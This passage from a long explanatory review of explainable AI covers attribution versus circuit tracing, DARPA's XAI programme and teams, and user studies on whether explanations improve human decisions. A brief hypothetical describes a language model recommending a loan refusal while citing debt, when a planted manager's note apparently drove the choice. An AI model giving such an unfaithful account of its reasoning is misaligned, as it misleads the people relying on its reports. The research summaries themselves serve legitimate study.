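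This is evidence that self-explanations help people predict what the model will do, but not that they describe how the model does it. The school method of addition would help someone predict the model's answers to other sums, because it and the model's own method both give the right total, but it would be a false account of how the model added 36 and 59.

### Inputs, reasons and mechanisms

| Approach | Question answered | Evidence | Access needed |
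|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Which parts of the prompt moved a chosen score? | Changes in the output when parts of the prompt are missing | Outputs; gradients for some methods |
| Self-explanation | What reasons does the model give for its answer? | The text itself, which needs checking against the model's behaviour | The model's text |
| Circuit tracing | Which internal steps led to the output? | Changes in the output when researchers alter internal units | Parameters and internal activity |

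For 36 + 59, an attribution would presumably show that both numbers mattered, but it could not show how the model added them. When SHAP uses only a model's outputs, it gives the same scores to any two models that return the same output for every input, so it cannot distinguish the school method from the two parallel paths.

Circuit tracing can identify intermediate steps in a language model's computation, and researchers can check its findings by experiment. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the tracing showed an intermediate step for Texas. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas units with those for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. That change is much stronger evidence for an intermediate step than the model mentioning Texas in a sentence.

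However, the tracing follows an approximate copy of the model, which can differ from the original, and it does not explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from those successes. Anthropic reports that understanding the result takes a few hours of human work even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a chain of thought can run to thousands of words.

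Suppose a bank gives a language model a loan file and asks for a recommendation. The file contains a note that the branch manager would prefer a refusal. The model recommends refusal and cites the applicant's debt. If the bank suspects that the note influenced the recommendation, it can delete the note and run the model again several times, much as the researchers did with their hints. If the model then usually recommends approval, the note mattered, regardless of what the model wrote about debt. An attribution method that treats each sentence as a player might reveal the note's influence even if nobody had suspected it. Neither test would show how the model combined the note with the facts about debt, and a bank that rents its model from another company usually cannot inspect the model's internals to find out.

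## What did DARPA's Explainable AI programme try to do, and what did it find?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities and companies to work for a few years on technical problems it considers important to the US military. In 2015 it began planning a programme on explaining machine-learning systems. David Gunning, the programme's manager, presented the plan to possible bidders in August 2016. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) argued that AI systems would be of limited use if they could not explain their decisions, and that this was especially serious for armed forces that wanted to work alongside autonomous machines.

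Gunning had two kinds of user in mind. One was an intelligence analyst whose software searches large amounts of video and text and flags items of interest. Many flags are false alarms, so the analyst has to decide which to pursue. The other was an operator who sends drones on missions and has to decide which future tasks to leave to them. Both need to understand the model only so that they can make these decisions. Fields outside the military have similar users, and his November 2017 programme update also listed transportation, medicine, finance and law.

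DARPA therefore defined explainable AI by what its users would understand. According to Gunning and Aha, an explainable system can explain its reasons to a person, describe its own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. This requires much more than an attribution. The analyst could not learn from an attribution, for instance, that her software often confuses trucks with buses at night. DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly to signal its interest in the psychology of explanation.

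### Three strategies

The plan assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain. Gunning illustrated this with a graph with deep learning at one end, accurate but opaque, and decision trees at the other. He labelled the graph "notional", meaning that the positions did not come from measurements. Some researchers dispute that the trade-off holds in general. DARPA asked for methods that would make models easier to explain while keeping their performance high, and did not set out to test whether the trade-off was real.

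It expected these methods to follow three strategies:

- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or trains another network to produce explanations of it.
- Interpretable models have a structure that people can follow, such as a list of rules or a diagram of causes.
- Model induction treats a finished model as a black box, experiments on it, and infers a simpler model that approximates it.

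Gunning and Aha cite LIME as an example of model induction. KernelSHAP works in much the same way, so it belongs in that category too. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees, but it also explains a model that has already been trained. The programme therefore covered much more than the methods most people now associate with explainable AI, and much of its money went to building new kinds of model.

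DARPA does not appear to have funded SHAP. Lundberg and Lee's acknowledgements name the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the American Cancer Society. Gunning and Aha do not list Lundberg and Lee's university, the University of Washington, among the members of DARPA's teams.

### Eleven teams, a psychology group and an evaluator

DARPA chose eleven teams to develop systems. Gunning had asked each team to include specialists in both machine learning and human-computer interaction, and expected to pay each one $800,000 to $2 million a year. At those rates, eleven teams would have cost $35 million to $88 million over four years.

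Three teams worked on both of DARPA's problem areas, data analytics (the analyst's problem) and autonomy (the operator's problem). The table lists the approaches that Gunning and Aha described in 2019.

| Lead organisation | Area | Approach to the model | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Networks that explain other networks, and networks built from separate modules | Explanations chosen to suit the user's beliefs |
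| Charles River Analytics | Both | A causal model inferred from experiments on the trained system | A narrative |
| UCLA | Both | Graphs of the objects, events and causes in a scene | A dialogue |
| Oregon State | Autonomy | Programs that learn some of their decisions by trial and error | Pictures and text for people testing the system |
| PARC | Autonomy | A learning system linked to a model of human cognition | A drone's flight path, divided into explained segments |
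| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | Explainable versions of trial-and-error learning | Interactive explanations of an agent's behaviour |
| SRI International | Analytics | Networks that mark the evidence they attend to | Answers with the visual evidence for them |
| Raytheon BBN | Analytics | Neurons labelled with concepts, and Grad-CAM | Statements, heat maps, similar cases and rejected alternatives |
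| UT Dallas | Analytics | Models that combine logic and probability | Explanations the user can correct |
| Texas A&M | Analytics | Simple models trained to imitate deep ones | Heat maps and clusters of topics |
| Rutgers | Analytics | A search for the training examples that best convey what a model has inferred | Those examples |

Several of these approaches are post-hoc. Charles River's system, for instance, searches a trained network for concepts that people use, then includes or removes each one and records how the output changes. It uses the results to build a model of cause and effect, which it presents to the user as a story. This resembles SHAP, except that it removes concepts rather than features. Texas A&M's imitation models may not be faithful to the deep models they imitate, because a simple model can agree with a deep one on most cases but reach its answers in a different way.

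A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation and advised the others. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists himself, Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller as its members. The Naval Research Laboratory, where David Aha worked, was the independent government evaluator.

### How DARPA wanted to measure an explanation

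Gunning and Aha rejected the idea of scoring explanations automatically. They held that an explanation is effective only if it helps a person, so the teams would have to run experiments with people. The evaluator set out four conditions for these experiments:

1. People use the new system with its explanations switched off.
2. People use the same system with an explanation for every decision.
3. People receive only part of each explanation.
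4. People use a leading conventional system that cannot explain itself.

The design separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of the new system itself. Suppose analysts find 70% of the important videos with a new system that gives explanations, and 60% with a conventional one. The explanations may have helped, or the new system may be better at finding videos. If analysts also find 70% with the explanations switched off, the explanations did not cause the improvement. The partial condition helps to show which component of an explanation improves performance.

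The evaluator grouped the measurements of an explanation's effect into five categories.

| Measure | What the experimenter examines |
|---|---|
| Goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria set in advance |
| Satisfaction | Whether users rate it as complete, useful and accurate |
| Mental model | Whether users understand the system and can predict what it will do |
| Task performance | Whether users do better at the job the system supports |
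| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether users know when to follow the system and when not to |

User satisfaction and task performance can move in opposite directions. A fluent explanation attached to every flag might please analysts but lead them to pursue more false alarms. Gunning's original plan also offered "extra credit" for explanations that let users find and correct a system's errors.

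### From the plan to the outcome

The programme was scheduled to spend 18 months on demonstrations and 30 months on further development and evaluation. It finished in 2021 with some of its most ambitious parts missing.

| | Plan of August 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems | Each team starts with its own, then all face common problems set by the evaluator | No common problems |
| Psychology | A summary of existing theories, then a working computational model of explanation | Theory and advice, but no computational model |
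| Quality of user studies | No scoring system | A system for scoring the design of studies |
| Software | Libraries and toolkits | The XAI Toolkit |

Gunning had hoped that the common problems might grow into an open international competition. By 2019 he and Aha were saying that the developers and the evaluator would choose the problems for the later tests. Dropping the common problems let each team work on a task that suited its methods, but it made the results very hard to compare, because a drone operator's success with one system can't be measured against an analyst's success with another.

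The computational model was supposed to predict how good and how effective an explanation would be, and the psychologists were to check its predictions against the teams' experiments. A reliable model would have let developers discard poor explanations without recruiting people to try them. In their 2021 review of the programme in *Applied AI Letters*, Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek call the attempt "a bridge too far". The schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019 already referred to a "theoretical" model instead of a computational one.

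The explanation scoring system, which was added to the original plan, rates the design of a user study, not the quality of the explanation. A high score is a reason to believe the study's result, whatever that result is.

About 12,700 people took part in the teams' user studies, an average of more than 1,100 per development team. This is a large number for research on explanations, but the retrospective does not combine the studies into an overall estimate of how much explanations helped. Such an estimate would have been hard to interpret because the tasks, measures and systems varied so much. Insiders also wrote the retrospective. Gunning had managed the programme, the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) names Matt Turek as its project lead, and the authors also included someone from the evaluation side.

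Some of the earlier claims are also hard to weigh because they were made without figures. In 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote that SRI's explanations substantially improved people's performance, and that Rutgers's examples enabled people to judge accurately when to trust a model's predictions. The teams' own papers are better evidence because they describe what participants saw and where the explanations failed.

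### Oregon State's four explanations

The Oregon State team compared two types of explanation in a simple war game (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 2019). A program controlled a tank in the middle of a map and had to attack an object in one of the four quarters around it. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies took damage. The program was a reinforcement-learning agent that had learned by trial and error, across 30,000 games, which actions earned points.

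Such an agent normally estimates one number for each possible action, the total future reward it expects, and takes the action with the highest number. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided the reward into six types, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and trained a separate network to predict each. The agent then added up the predictions:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and Q_c is the future reward of type c that the agent expects if it takes that action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent expects attacking a fort to bring +90 from damage to enemies and −40 from damage to allies, and attacking a tank to bring +45 and −5. The totals are 50 and 40, so it attacks the fort. The user sees the separate figures as "reward bars".

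The bars look like a SHAP chart, but they show the numbers the agent adds up to make its choice, so they cannot misrepresent that sum. They do not show how each network calculated its number, so the team used heat maps for that. The team changed one property of an object at a time, such as turning an enemy into a friend or changing its health by 30%, and coloured the object according to how much a bar changed.

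The experiment had 124 participants, mostly students with experience of strategy games. None had studied computer science or taken a course in AI. All of them saw the agent's actions and the score. One group also saw heat maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked them.

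People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Judging by the published test statistics, the explanations accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores between those two groups. People who saw only one explanation did not do significantly better than people who saw none. When the team pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than people who had not (p = 0.012), and the result for heat maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

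These probabilities may somewhat overstate how certain the results were. The team assigned one type of explanation to each session but analysed the participants as if they were independent. If one session happened to attract better players, its explanation would have looked more useful than it was.

The reward bars also revealed a fault in the agent. It predicted large losses from damaging its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random, which included firing on allies, and it had learned to predict more of these mistakes. The random actions stopped after training, but the predictions persisted. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen reward bars. Heat maps helped with a different observation, since ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death had seen them.

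### Good descriptions and poor predictions

Being able to describe the agent did not reliably help people predict its decisions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and on two of them no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. Both times, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, which baffled participants.

On three other decisions, people with both kinds of explanation predicted worst and people with none predicted best. One participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Participants with both kinds tried to account for everything they had seen and rejected the simple answer.

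Having both explanations also slowed people down at every decision, by more than the sum of the delays from each explanation alone. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. On four of the decisions, at least 75% of people without any explanation predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. Anderson and colleagues concluded that people need different explanations in different situations, and suggested letting users ask for more detail when they want it.

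A developer who measured only the written descriptions in this experiment would therefore conclude that more explanation is better, while one who measured only predictions on the three unfavourable decisions would conclude that it does harm. This is a practical reason to use several measures, as DARPA insisted. It also shows how much a study's findings can depend on the cases the researchers choose.

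### Giving people a procedure

Oregon State's researchers then changed their approach, as Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*. They suspected that people had trouble forming a coherent picture of the agent because it lacked a coherent model of the game. The agent could estimate the value of an action but could not predict what would happen next.

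Researchers built an agent for a game based on StarCraft II, a strategy game. The agent predicts the next state of the game for each possible move, then the states that could follow, and uses the resulting tree to choose its move. In a study of 22 students, half saw the full tree and half saw only its first level. Those with the full tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the others. Ten of the 11 students with the full tree made at least one such comment, compared with five of the other 11. The evidence is encouraging but modest, because the full tree gave students more to comment on and the counts do not show whether their comments were right.

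The biggest improvement came from a procedure for using the explanation. Oregon State adapted it from the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from an exercise. The procedure has seven steps, and the user repeats most of them for every decision under review. The user says what should happen, watches what does happen, looks at the explanation, says why the agent acted as it did, and writes down any lessons.

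In an online experiment, two groups of experienced players looked for ten known flaws in the agent's reasoning. Both groups had the same explanations, but only one followed the review procedure. Those who did reported an average of 13.2 problems each, against 6.3 in the other group. They also found a larger share of the real flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct, even though the procedure asked them to write more.

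This is strong evidence that how people work with an explanation can matter a great deal, at least for finding faults. Every participant had the explanations, so the result is not evidence that the explanations themselves helped. Dodge and colleagues think the procedure may have worked partly because people had to predict the agent's move before seeing it, but they did not test this step separately.

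### Berkeley's car that takes advice

The Berkeley team worked on letting users change a system as well as read its explanations. An earlier version of its self-driving software could describe what the car was doing and why, but the descriptions tended to mention common objects and leave out rarer, more important ones, such as construction cones. In another version, a passenger could give instructions during the journey, which improved the driving but required someone to keep giving them.

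Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, taught the advice to the system during training. The advice consisted of general rules, such as slowing down when the road is wet. The finished system works as follows:

1. One network divides the camera image into objects, such as cars, pedestrians and road.
2. Another writes a sentence about what matters in the scene, such as "the road is wet".
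3. A third turns this observation into a command, such as "slow down".
4. The controller combines the command with the image and predicts the car's speed and its path over the next three seconds.

On recorded human driving, the system matched or outperformed earlier ones at predicting what the driver did and at describing the scene. Kim and colleagues also report that, in driving-simulator tests, a system that takes advice can increase users' trust.

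Like a chain of thought, the command in this design feeds into the output, so it is more likely to be faithful than a sentence written afterwards. But the controller also receives the image, so it could brake for a pedestrian while the text mentions only the wet road. Replacing "slow down" with another command would test whether the path depends on the command.

The result on trust doesn't show whether people trusted the car appropriately. Suppose the software handles rain well and fog badly. A passenger who has seen it obey a rule about wet roads may become more willing to let it drive in both, which would leave her worse off in fog. To meet DARPA's standard, an experiment would have to show that people rely on the car more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

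### Objections from the psychologists

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the programme. Hoffman, Klein, Mueller and Clancey had helped to draw up the model behind DARPA's measurements. In that model, the system gives the user an explanation, which improves the user's understanding, and better understanding leads to better performance and appropriate trust. They later described this as "spoon feeding", because it treats an explanation as a finished product for the user to absorb.

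Their objection rested partly on a large collection of cases in which one person had tried to explain a complex system to another. Much of the effort came from the people receiving the explanations, who tested their ideas, looked for exceptions and revised their earlier beliefs. The psychologists concluded that a good system should help users explain it to themselves, for example by letting them change a case and see what happens, or by showing them where the system fails.

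They also questioned the habit of displaying an explanation with every decision, because people mostly want one when something surprises them or when they have a particular goal, and a permanent panel of reasons takes up screen space. They argued that trust rises and falls with experience rather than settling at a correct level once someone understands the system. It can collapse when a machine makes a mistake that no human would make, such as classifying a turtle as a rifle.

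The psychologists also criticised tools based on statistics or game theory, a description that fits SHAP. They thought the output of these tools does more to justify a system to other computer scientists than to explain it to anyone else. That is a fair criticism when the user is a drone operator, but developers are users too, and a list of scores may be just what a developer needs when looking for a leaked patient ID.

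Oregon State's results support much of this criticism. Its participants did best when a procedure made them predict, check and explain for themselves, and Dodge and colleagues came to see using explanations as a form of education. Clancey, who had worked decades earlier on computer programs that tutor students, had reached a similar view. The psychologists regretted that developers of explainable AI had paid so little attention to the findings of that older research.

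Testing such systems without spending years on it remains a problem. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022), in *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, insist that experiments are needed to show whether a soldier can rely on an AI system, and that they should assess the person and the machine working together. The psychologists wanted participants who do the job the system is meant for, and tasks that resemble that job. Researchers may learn little about an analyst with several programs open and a deadline by studying a student who uses a heat map to sort photographs of birds.

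Realistic tests with experts are expensive, however. Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) argue in *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in Empirically Evaluating Human–AI Work Systems* that developers cannot be expected to run a long series of large experiments on every prototype, and that some rules of laboratory research do not suit this work. Testing with a handful of experts can reveal that a display is confusing, but a small study can easily miss a modest benefit or show an apparent one that is due to chance. Even with 124 participants, researchers at Oregon State could not establish whether heat maps alone improved people's understanding of a simple game.

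## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

People can find an explanation helpful even when it makes their decisions worse. A loan officer who gets a bar chart explaining each risk estimate may like the chart and trust the model more, but neither reaction is evidence that she makes better decisions.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants read a summary and picked the matching article from a list. The task stood in for matching papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers. Some participants also saw highlights from popular explanation methods such as SHAP. They made significantly worse choices than those who saw no highlights, though most of them believed the highlights helped. In one example, SHAP failed to clearly highlight a passage about rising river levels, the detail that distinguished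 the right article from the others.

Many researchers still measure people's opinions of explanations rather than the effect on their decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In the study it rates as most rigorous, 118 people each saw one type of explanation, either counterfactual images, LIME or LRP. The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and such ratings cannot show whether the explanations would help a doctor diagnose more patients correctly.

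Asking people to predict the model's output is a more objective test, but it has a similar weakness. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which success at such predictions did not indicate whether explanations would help people with a real task.

### Appropriate reliance

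A more useful goal is appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose a model gives a loan officer the right advice on 80 of 100 applications. Without explanations, she follows 64 of the 80 right recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. She therefore makes 76 correct decisions, 64 by following the model and 12 by overruling it. With explanations, she follows 72 of the right recommendations and 16 of the wrong ones. She still makes 76 correct decisions, but she accepts twice as many of the model's mistakes.

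An experiment can detect over-reliance only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain from explanations, but its participants received only correct advice. In such a test, anything that persuades people to follow the advice more often will improve their accuracy, even if it would also persuade them to follow wrong advice.

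### Was it the explanation or the prediction?

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues asked five anaesthetists to judge from records of past operations whether patients were at risk of hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood. The doctors did much better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than without them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists their scores as 0.66 without the system and 0.78 with it, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

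The result is good evidence that the system as a whole could help doctors. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, doctors in the experiment never saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone could account for the entire gain. The model by itself scored 0.81, so the doctors would have done slightly better by always following it.

Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier experiments on fake hotel reviews, loan defaults and house prices. People did better with a model's predictions and explanations than on their own, but the model alone did better still. When a model is much more accurate than its users, they can improve by deferring to it. An explanation that encourages them to defer will therefore look useful even if it never helps anyone notice a mistake.

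One experiment in the imaging review separates the effect of a model's prediction from the effect of an explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with the prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map. The second increase was not statistically significant, and since the heat map always came last, practice could account for it.

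### Three fraud analysts

Amarasinghe and colleagues ran a more realistic test with Feedzai, a company that detects payment fraud. Three professional analysts reviewed past purchases from a large online shop. The shop's model automatically approves purchases with a low risk score and rejects those with a high one. Analysts check most of the cases in between, about 15% of which are fraudulent. They can approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

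The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each of seven conditions. In the five conditions with explanations, they saw six features, each coloured red if it raised the risk score and green if it lowered it. Two of these conditions used fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost through errors | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
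|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% |

The revenue figures compare the analysts' decisions with perfect ones. They account for each purchase's value, and treat a missed fraud as nearly four times as costly as blocking a genuine purchase of the same value. On this measure, the analysts did not do significantly better or worse with any of the explanation methods than with the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models, made them significantly slower.

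Yet the explanations made the analysts feel better informed. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, although the increase for SHAP was not statistically significant. They rated the quality of the information far lower when the explanations were fake, but their decisions were about as good as with the real ones.

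All three analysts saw the purchase details first, then the score, and then the explanations, so practice may account for part of the time they saved with the score. Practice probably doesn't explain why they slowed down again when the explanations appeared, since more practice should have made them faster. With only three people, the study is weak evidence about how other analysts would respond.

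An earlier study of the same analysts was more favourable to explanations. Jesus and colleagues reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) that the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and that adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. However, they selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent, and they counted every error equally. Accuracy is a poor guide to how well analysts do this job, because an analyst in the later study who approved every purchase would have missed every fraud and still been right about 85% of the time, more often than any accuracy in the table.

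### When the advice is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it.

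Each clinician saw two cases without a model and six with one. Three of the six had predictions from a standard model, and the other three had predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model relied on. The table shows how the clinicians' accuracy changed from a baseline of 73.0%.

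| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The true effect could be a small harm, or a benefit that restores more than half of the accuracy lost to biased predictions. The result is strong evidence that biased predictions mislead clinicians, and it gives no good reason to rely on heat maps as a safeguard. The benefit of heat maps with the standard model is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap considerably.

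Bansal and colleagues examined over-reliance in a larger experiment with 1,626 people recruited online. They judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The researchers chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as the average person, so participants could outperform it by catching its mistakes.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%, but people who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw LIME highlights of the words behind the answer were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the book reviews or the LSAT questions either. Highlights that one of the researchers chose by hand for the beer and book reviews did not significantly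 improve accuracy over LIME's.

These averages combine opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer tended to make people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, highlights improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's errors on these reviews were obvious to most readers, who then learned to rely on it less. Over-reliance therefore seems to depend partly on how easily people can spot the model's mistakes themselves.

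### Experts and planted problems

Data scientists know how models work, so they might seem more likely than clinicians or online volunteers to benefit from SHAP. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted income from US census data. Five used the SHAP package, and the other six used a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

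Kaur and colleagues planted problems for participants to find, as other researchers plant shortcuts to test heat maps. The table shows how many of the 11 participants noticed each problem.

| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| The model learned from 1994 data, which may no longer apply | 10 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages had been replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
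| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary groups | 3 |
| One type of job appeared under three names | 1 |

Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The replaced ages produced a sharp spike in the predictions at age 38. One participant using the additive model noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

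Most of these professionals did not find the faults, even with access to a tool and a printed tutorial. The study had no group without charts, so it cannot show whether the tools helped or hindered. The charts from SHAP and the additive model could only show a strange pattern for a person to investigate, not that someone had filled in missing ages.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but about as willing to put it into use. Across all groups, roughly two-thirds rated the model as ready. People who saw SHAP charts read them less accurately than people who saw charts of the additive model.

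Experience seems to affect how people use explanations. Kaur and colleagues found that more experienced data scientists were less willing to approve a model after seeing nonsensical charts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 data scientists, found that novices used interpretability tools out of curiosity, while experts were guided by efficiency and caution. Companies should therefore not assume that a new analyst will question SHAP charts as a senior colleague would.

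### Seeing the whole formula

Problems with SHAP or heat maps could simply mean that the explanations were unfaithful or incomplete. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues avoided this difficulty in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) by showing people the model itself. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices, except for one unusual apartment that the two versions of the model priced differently.

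People who saw a formula with only two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, were the best at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow the model more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not, even though the formula should have made the error easier to notice.

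This difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated all the prices before being introduced to the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those warned, people who saw the formula overruled the model about as much as people who did not. The researchers concluded that the formula had probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

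The formula described the model completely and exactly, so the result cannot be due to an unfaithful explanation. The participants were not property experts, and the experiments used only one kind of model. Still, the study is good evidence that a faithful explanation can make people worse at catching errors.

### Where explanations have helped

In 2024, Senoner and colleagues published some of the best evidence that explanations help. In their two experiments, factory workers checked electronic products for defects and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Some participants saw only the model's assessment, while others also saw a heat map of the suspicious areas. Performance was higher with heat maps, by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 points among the radiologists.

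Unlike Lundberg's experiment with anaesthetists, these experiments compared explained predictions with predictions alone, so the predictions cannot account for the difference. The participants were also doing tasks from their own jobs. The main limitation is that both tasks involved finding something visible in an image. If a heat map marks a scratch, a factory worker can check that spot without understanding how the model works.

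The error was harder to spot in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat map for the age-biased model highlighted areas of low bone density. Clinicians had to realise that the model was using the bones, that weak bones are a sign of old age, and that the model was using age as evidence of pneumonia.

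Chen and Talwalkar also report a benefit from information designed for a particular task. In the document-matching experiment, their group highlighted the most similar passages in the two documents. People who saw these highlights did better than people who saw none and people who saw highlights from standard explanation methods. The similarity highlights showed participants where to look in the documents, but didn't explain what had influenced the model's score.

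### The average effect

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Whether the system gave an explanation made no significant difference to this result.

The meta-analysis is better evidence of the general pattern than any single experiment. But it does not show that explanations never help, since an average can combine tasks like defect inspection, where explanations improved decisions, with others where they did harm. The experiments also differed in many other ways, such as the model's accuracy and the participants' skill.

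### Why people follow wrong advice

One possible cause of over-reliance is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. Some of Kaur and colleagues' participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One admitted to not fully understanding what SHAP values were but assumed that the package displayed them "for a reason". Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong, which also fits this account.

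But the fraud analysts and the surveyed data scientists both reacted badly to nonsensical explanations, so plausibility seems to matter more than the mere presence of an explanation. It is less clear that plausibility changes decisions, since neither group's doubts had much effect on what they did or recommended.

Another possible cause is that an explanation saves effort. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that begins with praise and ends with criticism. If the model wrongly labels it positive and highlights the first sentence, a reader might stop there and miss the criticism. In a pilot study, people were less likely to accept wrong advice when the display also highlighted the best evidence for the opposite answer. This supports the idea that one-sided highlights discourage people from checking, although the researchers did not measure how much of each review people read.

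Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, found a similar problem with a program that played an expanded version of noughts and crosses. They asked 69 people with no background in AI to predict its moves. About half could see the five moves the program had rated highest on its previous turn, and more than a third of this group specifically praised the list. It worked well as long as the game continued in the same direction. When the game changed course, people with the list were significantly more likely to pick one of its outdated moves than people without it.

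The apartment experiments suggest that an explanation can also give people so much to read that they overlook something odd about the case. These two problems need different remedies. If people seem to be taking a shortcut, a designer might show them evidence against the model's answer, but this could make things worse for people who already have too much to read.

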